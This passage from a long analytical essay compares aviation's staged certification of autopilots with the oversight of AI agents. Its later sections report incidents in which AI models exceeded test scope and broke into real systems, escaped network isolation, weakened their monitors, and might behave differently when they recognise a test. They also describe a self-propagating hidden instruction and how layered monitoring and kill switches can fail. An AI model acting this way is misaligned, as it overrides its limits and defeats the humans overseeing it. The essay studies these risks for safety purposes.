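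Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not issued its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will connect the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also extended its draft guidance, which is separate from the rules, to Level 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals for Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expected approval for Level 3B in 2050.

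Industry is writing the more detailed engineering standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and its American partner SAE calls ARP6983 or AS6983. Zietsman gave December 2026 as the target for publication, and Christensen and colleagues still called it "forthcoming" in August. The standard would have developers trace a model back to its data and training, instead of tracing code to requirements. They would also set statistical limits on performance and show that they have covered the full range of operating conditions.

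Those limits are hard to establish. In its guidance, EASA asks for a bound on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data, but acknowledges that the known mathematical bounds are usually too loose for large networks. Researchers have also proved selected properties of small networks. They used one tool, Reluplex, to check ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but its computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

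### A lookup table around a neural network

Christensen and colleagues at the German aerospace centre DLR avoid both problems for one kind of task. Their example is ACAS X, a new system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of possible encounters and stored it in a table. The raw table is hundreds of gigabytes. Even a much reduced version needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte.

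A neural network can compress the table, but it makes mistakes, and a wrong answer could turn an aircraft towards the one it is trying to avoid. The team's "safety net" corrects them:

1. Engineers train the network on the entire table. They keep no examples back for testing, because the network only has to memorize answers that are already known.
2. They run it on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
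3. They store the correct advice for each entry it got wrong in a small lookup table.
4. In flight, the computer rounds the situation to the nearest entry and looks there first. If it finds the entry, it uses the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network's.

The team built this for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X:

| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the full table | 2.2 million | 36 million |
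| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and lookup table | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On its own, the turning network would give wrong advice for about 7,500 entries, but the lookup table corrects all of them. A less accurate network would need a larger table, and so more memory, but would be just as safe. Both versions answered in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and ACAS X needs only one answer a second. Reviewers do not have to understand the network's weights, because the engineers have checked every answer.

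The guarantee covers only the table entries, and real encounters fall between them. The turning version uses 41 bearings, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. At that spacing, rounding to the nearest bearing can misplace the other aircraft by nearly 800 feet at a range of 10,000 feet. The original tables blend the advice from neighbouring entries instead of rounding. An earlier team proved agreement over continuous regions in 2021, but only for aircraft at fixed speeds and at a single moment in the encounter.

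The simplified versions are also much smaller than the real system. The turning version assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full vertical table would have about 32 times as many entries as theirs. They think tighter storage could shrink their vertical version to about 20 MiB. If the network's error rate stayed the same, the full table would then take about 640 MiB, more than the flight computer's 512 MiB. The approach is sound as a demonstration, but they have not shown that the full system would fit.

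The safety net also depends on having the right answers in advance. If the designers of ACAS X misjudged how pilots respond to its advice, the safety net would reproduce their mistake. No complete table of correct answers exists for a network that looks for runways, let alone for a general-purpose AI agent. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has more than a million trillion trillion possible versions, far too many to check one by one.

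## 2022 to 2026: the pace of AI compared with the pace of autopilots

EASA reportedly expects to wait until at least 2035 before approving any AI that decides or acts in an aircraft. But in 2026, millions of people gave AI agents that kind of authority on phones and office computers. The pace of AI therefore includes both how fast its capability grows and how fast people let it act without asking them first.

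For autopilots, these rates differed greatly. Twenty-eight years passed between Crane's automatic landing and the Trident's first automatic flare with passengers, partly because the technology wasn't ready, but also because airlines and regulators chose to wait for evidence.

### From answering to acting

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only write text that a person had to act on. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a model that could work a computer's mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser, followed in January 2025 and asked for confirmation before important steps such as purchases.

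OpenAI's current agents, called Dots, have more freedom. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they can browse the web on their own initiative, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them for its more expensive plans in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's competing agent, Muse, spread quickly. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half.

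About two years therefore passed between the first public test and mass use, compared with 28 for automatic landing. But an agent that books a hotel is more like an autopilot cruising with the pilot awake than one landing in fog. Cruise autopilots also spread quickly, from one airline's first installation in 1931 to about 1,000 aircraft in 1938.

A bigger difference is who grants the authority. An airline needed a certified design and then a regulator's permission for each weather limit. A user of Dots connects an account, and the agent can then make both small and large purchases with it. People may also have very little time to step in, because nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it.

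### Measuring capability by task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people carry out tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form:

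chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)ᵇ)

Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent has a 50 percent chance of success when the task length equals the horizon. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish faster than people.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. Its estimate for the period since 2023 had been 165 days with an older set of tasks, with a range of 129 to 211, so changing the tasks shortened the estimate by about a month. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities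 are still growing exponentially.

At 131 days per doubling, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year. An airline also needs about a year to work its way down to the lowest visibility limits, but its aircraft stay the same during that time.

The trend is more certain than any single measurement. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true horizon could have barely changed or grown thirteenfold. METR had too few long tasks to tell the strongest models apart. In the title of a later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

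Outside analysts have checked METR’s time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

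### Success half the time

The 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to how much authority an agent should have, because no airline would buy an autopilot that failed half its landings. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, but not a 99 percent one, because measuring that would require many more tasks. Fithian's analysis used 228 tasks, and by the calculation applied earlier to landings, even a perfect score on all of them would rule out only failure rates above about 1.3 percent.

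The curve gives a rough idea of the gap. With b equal to 1 and a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, the others would be:

| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43 seconds |

If the time horizon in every row doubled every 131 days, an agent would reach 99 percent on 12-hour tasks about 2.4 years after it reached 50 percent. METR expects similar trends at higher reliability, but nobody has tested the curve that far out. Failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. Among tasks near its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who knew which tasks the agent always completed could safely delegate those.

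Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and mostly scored automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes for real research work at OpenAI. Comparing the same models reduced the ratio to 33.

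Naam's conversion relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score that may not translate well into hours. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible. But a smaller test supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work at the research institute Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

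These results suggest that task length overstates how much unsupervised work an agent is ready for. They are consistent with the rapid trend, because a model can improve quickly and still be unreliable.

### A new model every two months

METR's log of measurements also shows how quickly models replace one another. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, or about one every two months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In mid-November 2026, a single newsletter, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

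Evaluation takes up a good part of such an interval. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's horizon and skips some models. METR (2026) assessed a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR reached those conclusions on 23 September and published them almost seven weeks later, on 9 November.

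At this rate, about three new models would come out during one of the FAA's six-month stages. After changing an ILS receiver, a manufacturer can keep its earlier evidence by flying a short series of landings. Engineers have no equivalent test for a new AI model, which the developer usually wants to be different from the old one.

### Thirty million actions in three days

Aviation was always short of operating experience, which AI agents can accumulate quickly. Suppose each of 10 million users lets an agent take one consequential action a day, such as sending a business email or paying a bill. The agents would take 30 million actions in three days. The 50 aircraft in the earlier example would need about 411 years to make that many landings. If none of the 30 million actions failed, the same formula would rule out failure rates above one in 10 million.

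The example overstates use, because not everyone who sets up an account uses it every day. Even so, there would be enough actions, and the difficulty would be learning from them.

An automatic landing that misses the runway is obvious, but an AI agent can misread a contract or leave an important condition out of an email, and the mistake may cause no trouble for months. If users notice only one failure in a thousand, 30 million actions without a reported failure rule out only failure rates above one in 10,000. At that rate, the agents would fail 1,000 times a day. Boeing had a similar problem with unreported errors in the 737's altimeters.

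The actions that matter most may also be rare. If one in a million involves something like moving a family's savings, three days of use would include about 30 of them. Thirty successes rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent:

| Period | All actions | High-stakes actions | Failure rates ruled out if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | 30 million | 30 | above 1 in 10 |
| Two months, about one model's turn | 600 million | 600 | above 1 in 200 |
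| About 8,200 years | 30 trillion | 30 million | above 1 in 10 million |

By the time the evidence in the middle row is complete, the company may have replaced the model. Some of the old evidence should apply to the new model, because successive models share training methods and data, but nobody has a good way to calculate how much. A company could keep one model in service longer to gather more evidence, but its users would have to do without the newer one.

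The 30 million actions are also not independent trials. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a web page with hidden instructions that mislead one copy may mislead all the others that visit it. A record without failures might only mean that nobody had written such a page yet. The triplex autopilot had the same common-cause problem on a much smaller scale.

### Forecasts for the next two years

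In November 2026 several forecasters concluded that AI capability was about to grow even faster. Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study with unusual access to the company. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI (summarized in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim.

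If the claim is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out with a simple model. Better software and more computing power both improve AI, so doubling overall progress without extra computing takes software progress two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

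speed of software progress = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making software progress three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is therefore four to nine times the labour, rising to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

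The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, considers this estimate provisional. He uses "Minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, which is a lower bar.

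The AI Futures Project first overestimated the pace of AI progress and then underestimated it, which is a reason for caution in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the AI-driven acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report.

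Others with similar information expect slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50 percent. Even Erdil's estimate is worrying for anyone who wants AI to follow the autopilot's path, because the end of 2028 is about two years away, and the Trident took two years and eight months to get from autoflare to its first approval for fully automatic landing.

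### The case for slow adoption

The best-known argument that authority will lag anyway is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish inventing a method from building products on it, and both from the slower process of changing organizations to use them. Their historical example is electricity, from which factories took decades to gain much because owners first had to reorganize buildings and work to suit electric motors.

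Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate to its developer but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like that make institutions cautious and lead to regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power to affect the world, and argue that people can restrict that power even as capability grows.

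Automatic landing and EASA's timetable for AI in cockpits fit this account well. The weak results on open-ended work also fit it. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this kind of shortfall was no surprise.

But the argument depends on someone having the power to say no. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply, pointed out that professionals were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. Muse's 10 million accounts show how quickly authority can spread when each user decides alone. Pilots also decided for themselves in a few cases, despite aviation's regulators, as when the Colorado crew left Autoland flying an aircraft they could have flown themselves.

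The slow-adoption argument is weakest inside AI companies. A hospital may take years to approve an agent, but an AI company can use one for its own research the day training ends. Cotra's calculation is about that kind of use. Capabilities could therefore keep growing rapidly while hospitals and airlines were still deciding whether to adopt last year's model.

In a joint essay in November 2025, members of the two camps agreed that existing AI behaves like a normal technology and that a much stronger general AI would not. They still disagreed about how soon anyone would build such an AI.

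### Gradual or abrupt takeoff

Aviation's stepwise method relies on each step being similar enough to the last that experience with one is evidence about the next. An older dispute in AI safety is about whether AI will develop in such steps. In that dispute, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, has long argued that AI could become far more capable abruptly. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzees', yet humans went to the Moon, so in his view a modest improvement in the right place might produce an enormous gain in ability. An AI that could improve itself might then go from below human ability to above it too quickly for anyone to learn from the stages in between.

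Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a powerful technology first. Many competing companies would find and use small improvements as they became available. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year.

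Yudkowsky objected that regulation and slow institutions could keep AI out of most of the economy until very late, so world output might barely change before an AI became dangerous. People who expect slow adoption agree with him about these delays but draw the opposite conclusion from them.

World output growth has not come close to 19 percent, so the economic test remains undecided. The evidence on capability has mostly favoured Christiano. METR's horizons followed a fairly steady exponential trend from 2019. Companies greatly enlarged their training runs in 2025, but in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) saw only somewhat faster progress and no very large jumps. Greenblatt estimated that the horizons doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

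Yudkowsky did better on one prediction. In late 2021, Christiano gave about an 8 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Someone who had trusted the two equally should, on that result alone, have favoured Yudkowsky by about two to one. The result shows that AI gained one skill earlier than Christiano expected, but it doesn't show that the skill arrived suddenly.

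Gradual progress in AI has proved less reassuring than it once sounded. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano estimates about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

Smooth growth can be very fast. Suppose the task horizon now doubles in 131 days and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take 2.3 years, compared with 3.6 years if the doubling time stayed constant. No single model would look like a break from the trend, but the tenth doubling would take 51 days, less than a third as long as one of the FAA's six-month stages.

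## 2025 to 2026: the aviation method applied to AI agents

Faster progress leaves less time to collect evidence, but the stepwise method also depends on what kind of system the evidence is about. Autopilots gained authority under five conditions:

1. The task was bounded. A landing system flew a known path to a surveyed runway.
2. Engineers could analyse the system's behaviour, using short formulas and measured failure rates.
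3. Its backups failed almost independently of one another.
4. A pilot could override it or switch it off.
5. An outside body, such as the FAA, had to permit each extension of its authority.

Aviation did not always meet these conditions, as with the 737 MAX. General-purpose AI agents are further from meeting them, but some other machine-learning software comes close.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best evidence that software trained on data can earn authority in stages. Waymo, the largest American operator, uses neural networks to recognize other road users and predict what they will do. It opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities, and began taking passengers on freeways in late 2025. The company maps each area in detail before offering service there, and the cars stay inside the mapped area.

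The cars also have backup steering, brakes and computers, and in most emergencies they can stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. Waymo needs state permits to operate in California. The state suspended the permits of a rival, Cruise, in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and the company's driverless taxis never returned to service.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same places, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and has driven much farther since.

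Waymo employees wrote the paper. Its result depends on how well the human crash figures account for road type and unreported crashes. Most of the driving was on city streets in mild climates. Deaths are also too rare for 56.7 million miles to show much about the risk of a fatal crash. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the formula applied earlier to landings, the cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that they beat that average.

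Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a mistake can appear across the fleet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Later that month a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco. Remote staff could help individual cars, but so many sent requests for confirmation at once that replies were slow, and stopped cars blocked junctions.

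Even so, the stepwise method has worked for driverless taxis. Their success shows that engineers do not have to understand every weight in a network if the task has clear limits and its worst failures are obvious.

### Setting limits on an agent's task

A user can ask one agent to book a flight, rewrite a program or move money, so its task has no fixed limits. Written instructions do not reliably set them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for public models were off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

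A firmer boundary restricts what the agent can do, whatever it tries. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes this for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Engineers list the safe ranges for temperature, pressure and other measurements. A separate controller then makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the equipment within them. For a reactor that must stay below a set temperature, the rule could be:

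highest heating rate = γ × (temperature limit − present temperature)

γ is a constant that the designer chooses. With a limit of 80°C and γ at 0.1 per minute, the controller lets the temperature rise by 2°C per minute at 60°C but only 0.2°C per minute at 78°C. If the AI commands a rise of 1°C per minute at 60°C, the controller doesn't change the command. The rule has the same form as Taylor's flare law, which made the descent rate proportional to the remaining height. The rule works for dangers that a sensor can measure, which excludes risks such as a misleading email.

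Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose limiting how much an agent does without its user:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, while the user plans the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, but asks for advice |
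| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or needs permission |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything, and the user has only an emergency off switch |

A developer can run a very capable model at a low level of autonomy, just as an airline can choose to use a fail-operational autopilot only in clear weather. Under the proposal, an outside body would issue a certificate stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", or evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body would then run its own private tests. One test starts with the agent working alone and adds human help in stages until the agent succeeds often enough.

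The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. A developer who added a tool that could change a database would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change might need only a quick review. Zietsman wants a similar rule for the written instructions that govern an agent, which would become invalid when circumstances changed unless someone showed that the change did not matter.

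These ideas carry over the FAA's practice of approving particular equipment for particular conditions. But a level describes how much the user takes part, not how well. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop people approving actions without reading them, and how an agent can tell which actions are important enough to need approval. A Level 4 certificate is therefore worth little if the approver is as inattentive as some of the pilots in Beringer and Harris's simulator.

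### Analysing what an agent will do

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, try to give learned software a numerical limit like aviation's. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. Testers then check the network without looking inside it:

1. They take an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies, with glare or scratches on the lens.
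2. For each copy, they record how strongly the network favours the best wrong answer.
3. They fit a bell curve to those scores and estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
4. They repeat this for many photographs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

Like measuring touchdown points, this method uses how close the system came to failing as well as whether it failed. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates were within 1 percent of exact calculations.

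An accuracy of 1 percent is a long way from one in a billion. The method sets its margin with a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality:

number of photographs = ln(1 / α) / (2 × margin²)

Here α is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. With α at 1 percent, a margin of one in 1,000 requires about 2.3 million photographs. A margin of one in a billion, the target in Levy and Perl's example of a car's emergency braking, requires about 2.3 billion billion. A computer checking a billion photographs a second would need about 73 years to check them all. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very cautious, so a better formula might require fewer photographs, but for now the method can support only modest claims.

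Language models are harder still. When testers introduce random typing errors, the scores often do not follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee then fails. Levy and Perl also cite a finding that minor formatting changes made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. The certificate would not cover deliberate attacks, which developers have to expect when an agent reads web pages.

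AI companies are therefore turning to safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as aviation's, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

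Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such an argument. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims the developers did not intend) unlikely in the current ones. This resembles an airline's appeal to its service record, but the record comes from different models than the ones being assessed. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

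Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

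The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a deeper study might have reached a more or less favourable conclusion. Still, its reasoning is close to the 1950s case for the weak servo, which was safe because it could not push hard enough to do much harm. A manufacturer could keep a servo weak for decades, but AI developers are trying to make their models stronger, so this part of the safety argument stops holding as they succeed. METR took a similar position on AI that speeds up AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

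### When a system can recognize a test

A faulty servo will stick at 50 feet whether or not an inspector is on board, so a hundred supervised landings are evidence about the next unsupervised one. An AI model, however, can sometimes tell from its surroundings that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. This can happen if training rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests, even if the model has no secret plan.

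Suppose an agent recognizes that it is being tested in 99 of every 100 tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest, it behaves as it would in real use. After 100,000 tests without a failure, engineers who did not know this would rule out failure rates above 3 in 100,000. But only about 1,000 of the tests showed how the agent behaves in real use, so the results rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000. If the agent recognized every test, the results would not rule out any failure rate in real use.

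Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, although people had deliberately programmed them to do it. Their software detected the official emissions test and fully reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

Developers can likewise watch agents doing real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long tasks. Their use revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it learned. Airline service exposed the faults in Eastern's autopilot in the same way, and OpenAI's experience is good evidence for introducing agents in stages.

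However, real use mostly shows how an agent handles ordinary situations. If the agent can tell when it is being monitored, even a long service record may not predict how it behaves unmonitored. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. A model that behaves well only when it believes the situation is real can therefore do damage when it makes this mistake.

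### Backups that share a weakness

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of protection. The company trains a model to behave as intended, limits what it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what it does. If one layer fails, another should contain the harm or at least raise an alarm. As with autopilot channels, multiple layers help only to the extent that they fail independently.

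According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet during a security test in July 2026. But they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it both to exchange messages and to get onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

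The remedy resembles the approach of the VC10's designers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and separated its networks, so that a single breach should not be enough to reach the internet.

Monitoring is harder to make independent, because much of it relies on other AI models. OpenAI starts with simple detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

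After finding the last of the four break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, more than any human team could read, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no other cases as serious as those four. But an earlier automated search had missed a set of records that included one of the four, and a model reviewing related models may miss the same problems they do.

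The text that monitors read can also mislead them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, describes another shared weakness, which OpenAI reproduced in simulations. A hidden instruction made an agent copy that instruction into its output, where it could take over the next agent that read it. Smiths had analysed how a fault might spread in this way between the Trident's channels, but it could work from a fixed wiring diagram.

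OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents sometimes weakened the systems monitoring them. A failing autopilot channel could weaken its comparator only by accident.

### Stopping an agent

Agents have an advantage over autopilots because most of them can simply stop, while a pilot who disengages an autopilot has to fly the aircraft. The difficulty is stopping agents before they do something that can't be undone.

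On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before staff stopped it. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch had failed.

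OpenAI has since built a central system called the Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It cuts off the model itself, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the Control Room fails, the models stop too, much as the relays in the VC10's comparator opened when the comparator's own circuit broke.

An agent that takes one action every five seconds would take 1,800 actions in two and a half hours but seven in 35 seconds, which is a large improvement. But OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem, and at the same rate they would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds.

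The 35 seconds also start only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. The FAA's hardover tests similarly counted the pilot's delay from the moment the pilot recognized the failure. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, an alert could take 30 minutes, and staff then had up to 30 more to decide whether it was a false alarm. By November, the system stopped a job automatically if it detected that a model had reached the internet. Stopping subtler misbehaviour still depends on someone recognizing it.

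### Who gives permission

OpenAI now moves its models through three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move:

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, for real work | Alignment, automatic blocking and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | Alignment, automatic blocking and later investigation |

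This looks like an airline progressing to landings in lower visibility, but the steps are much larger. When a model moves to internal use, it gains access to the internet, staff messages, the company's source code and its computing systems. OpenAI also relies more on alignment at the later stages, although it says research does not yet allow anyone to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

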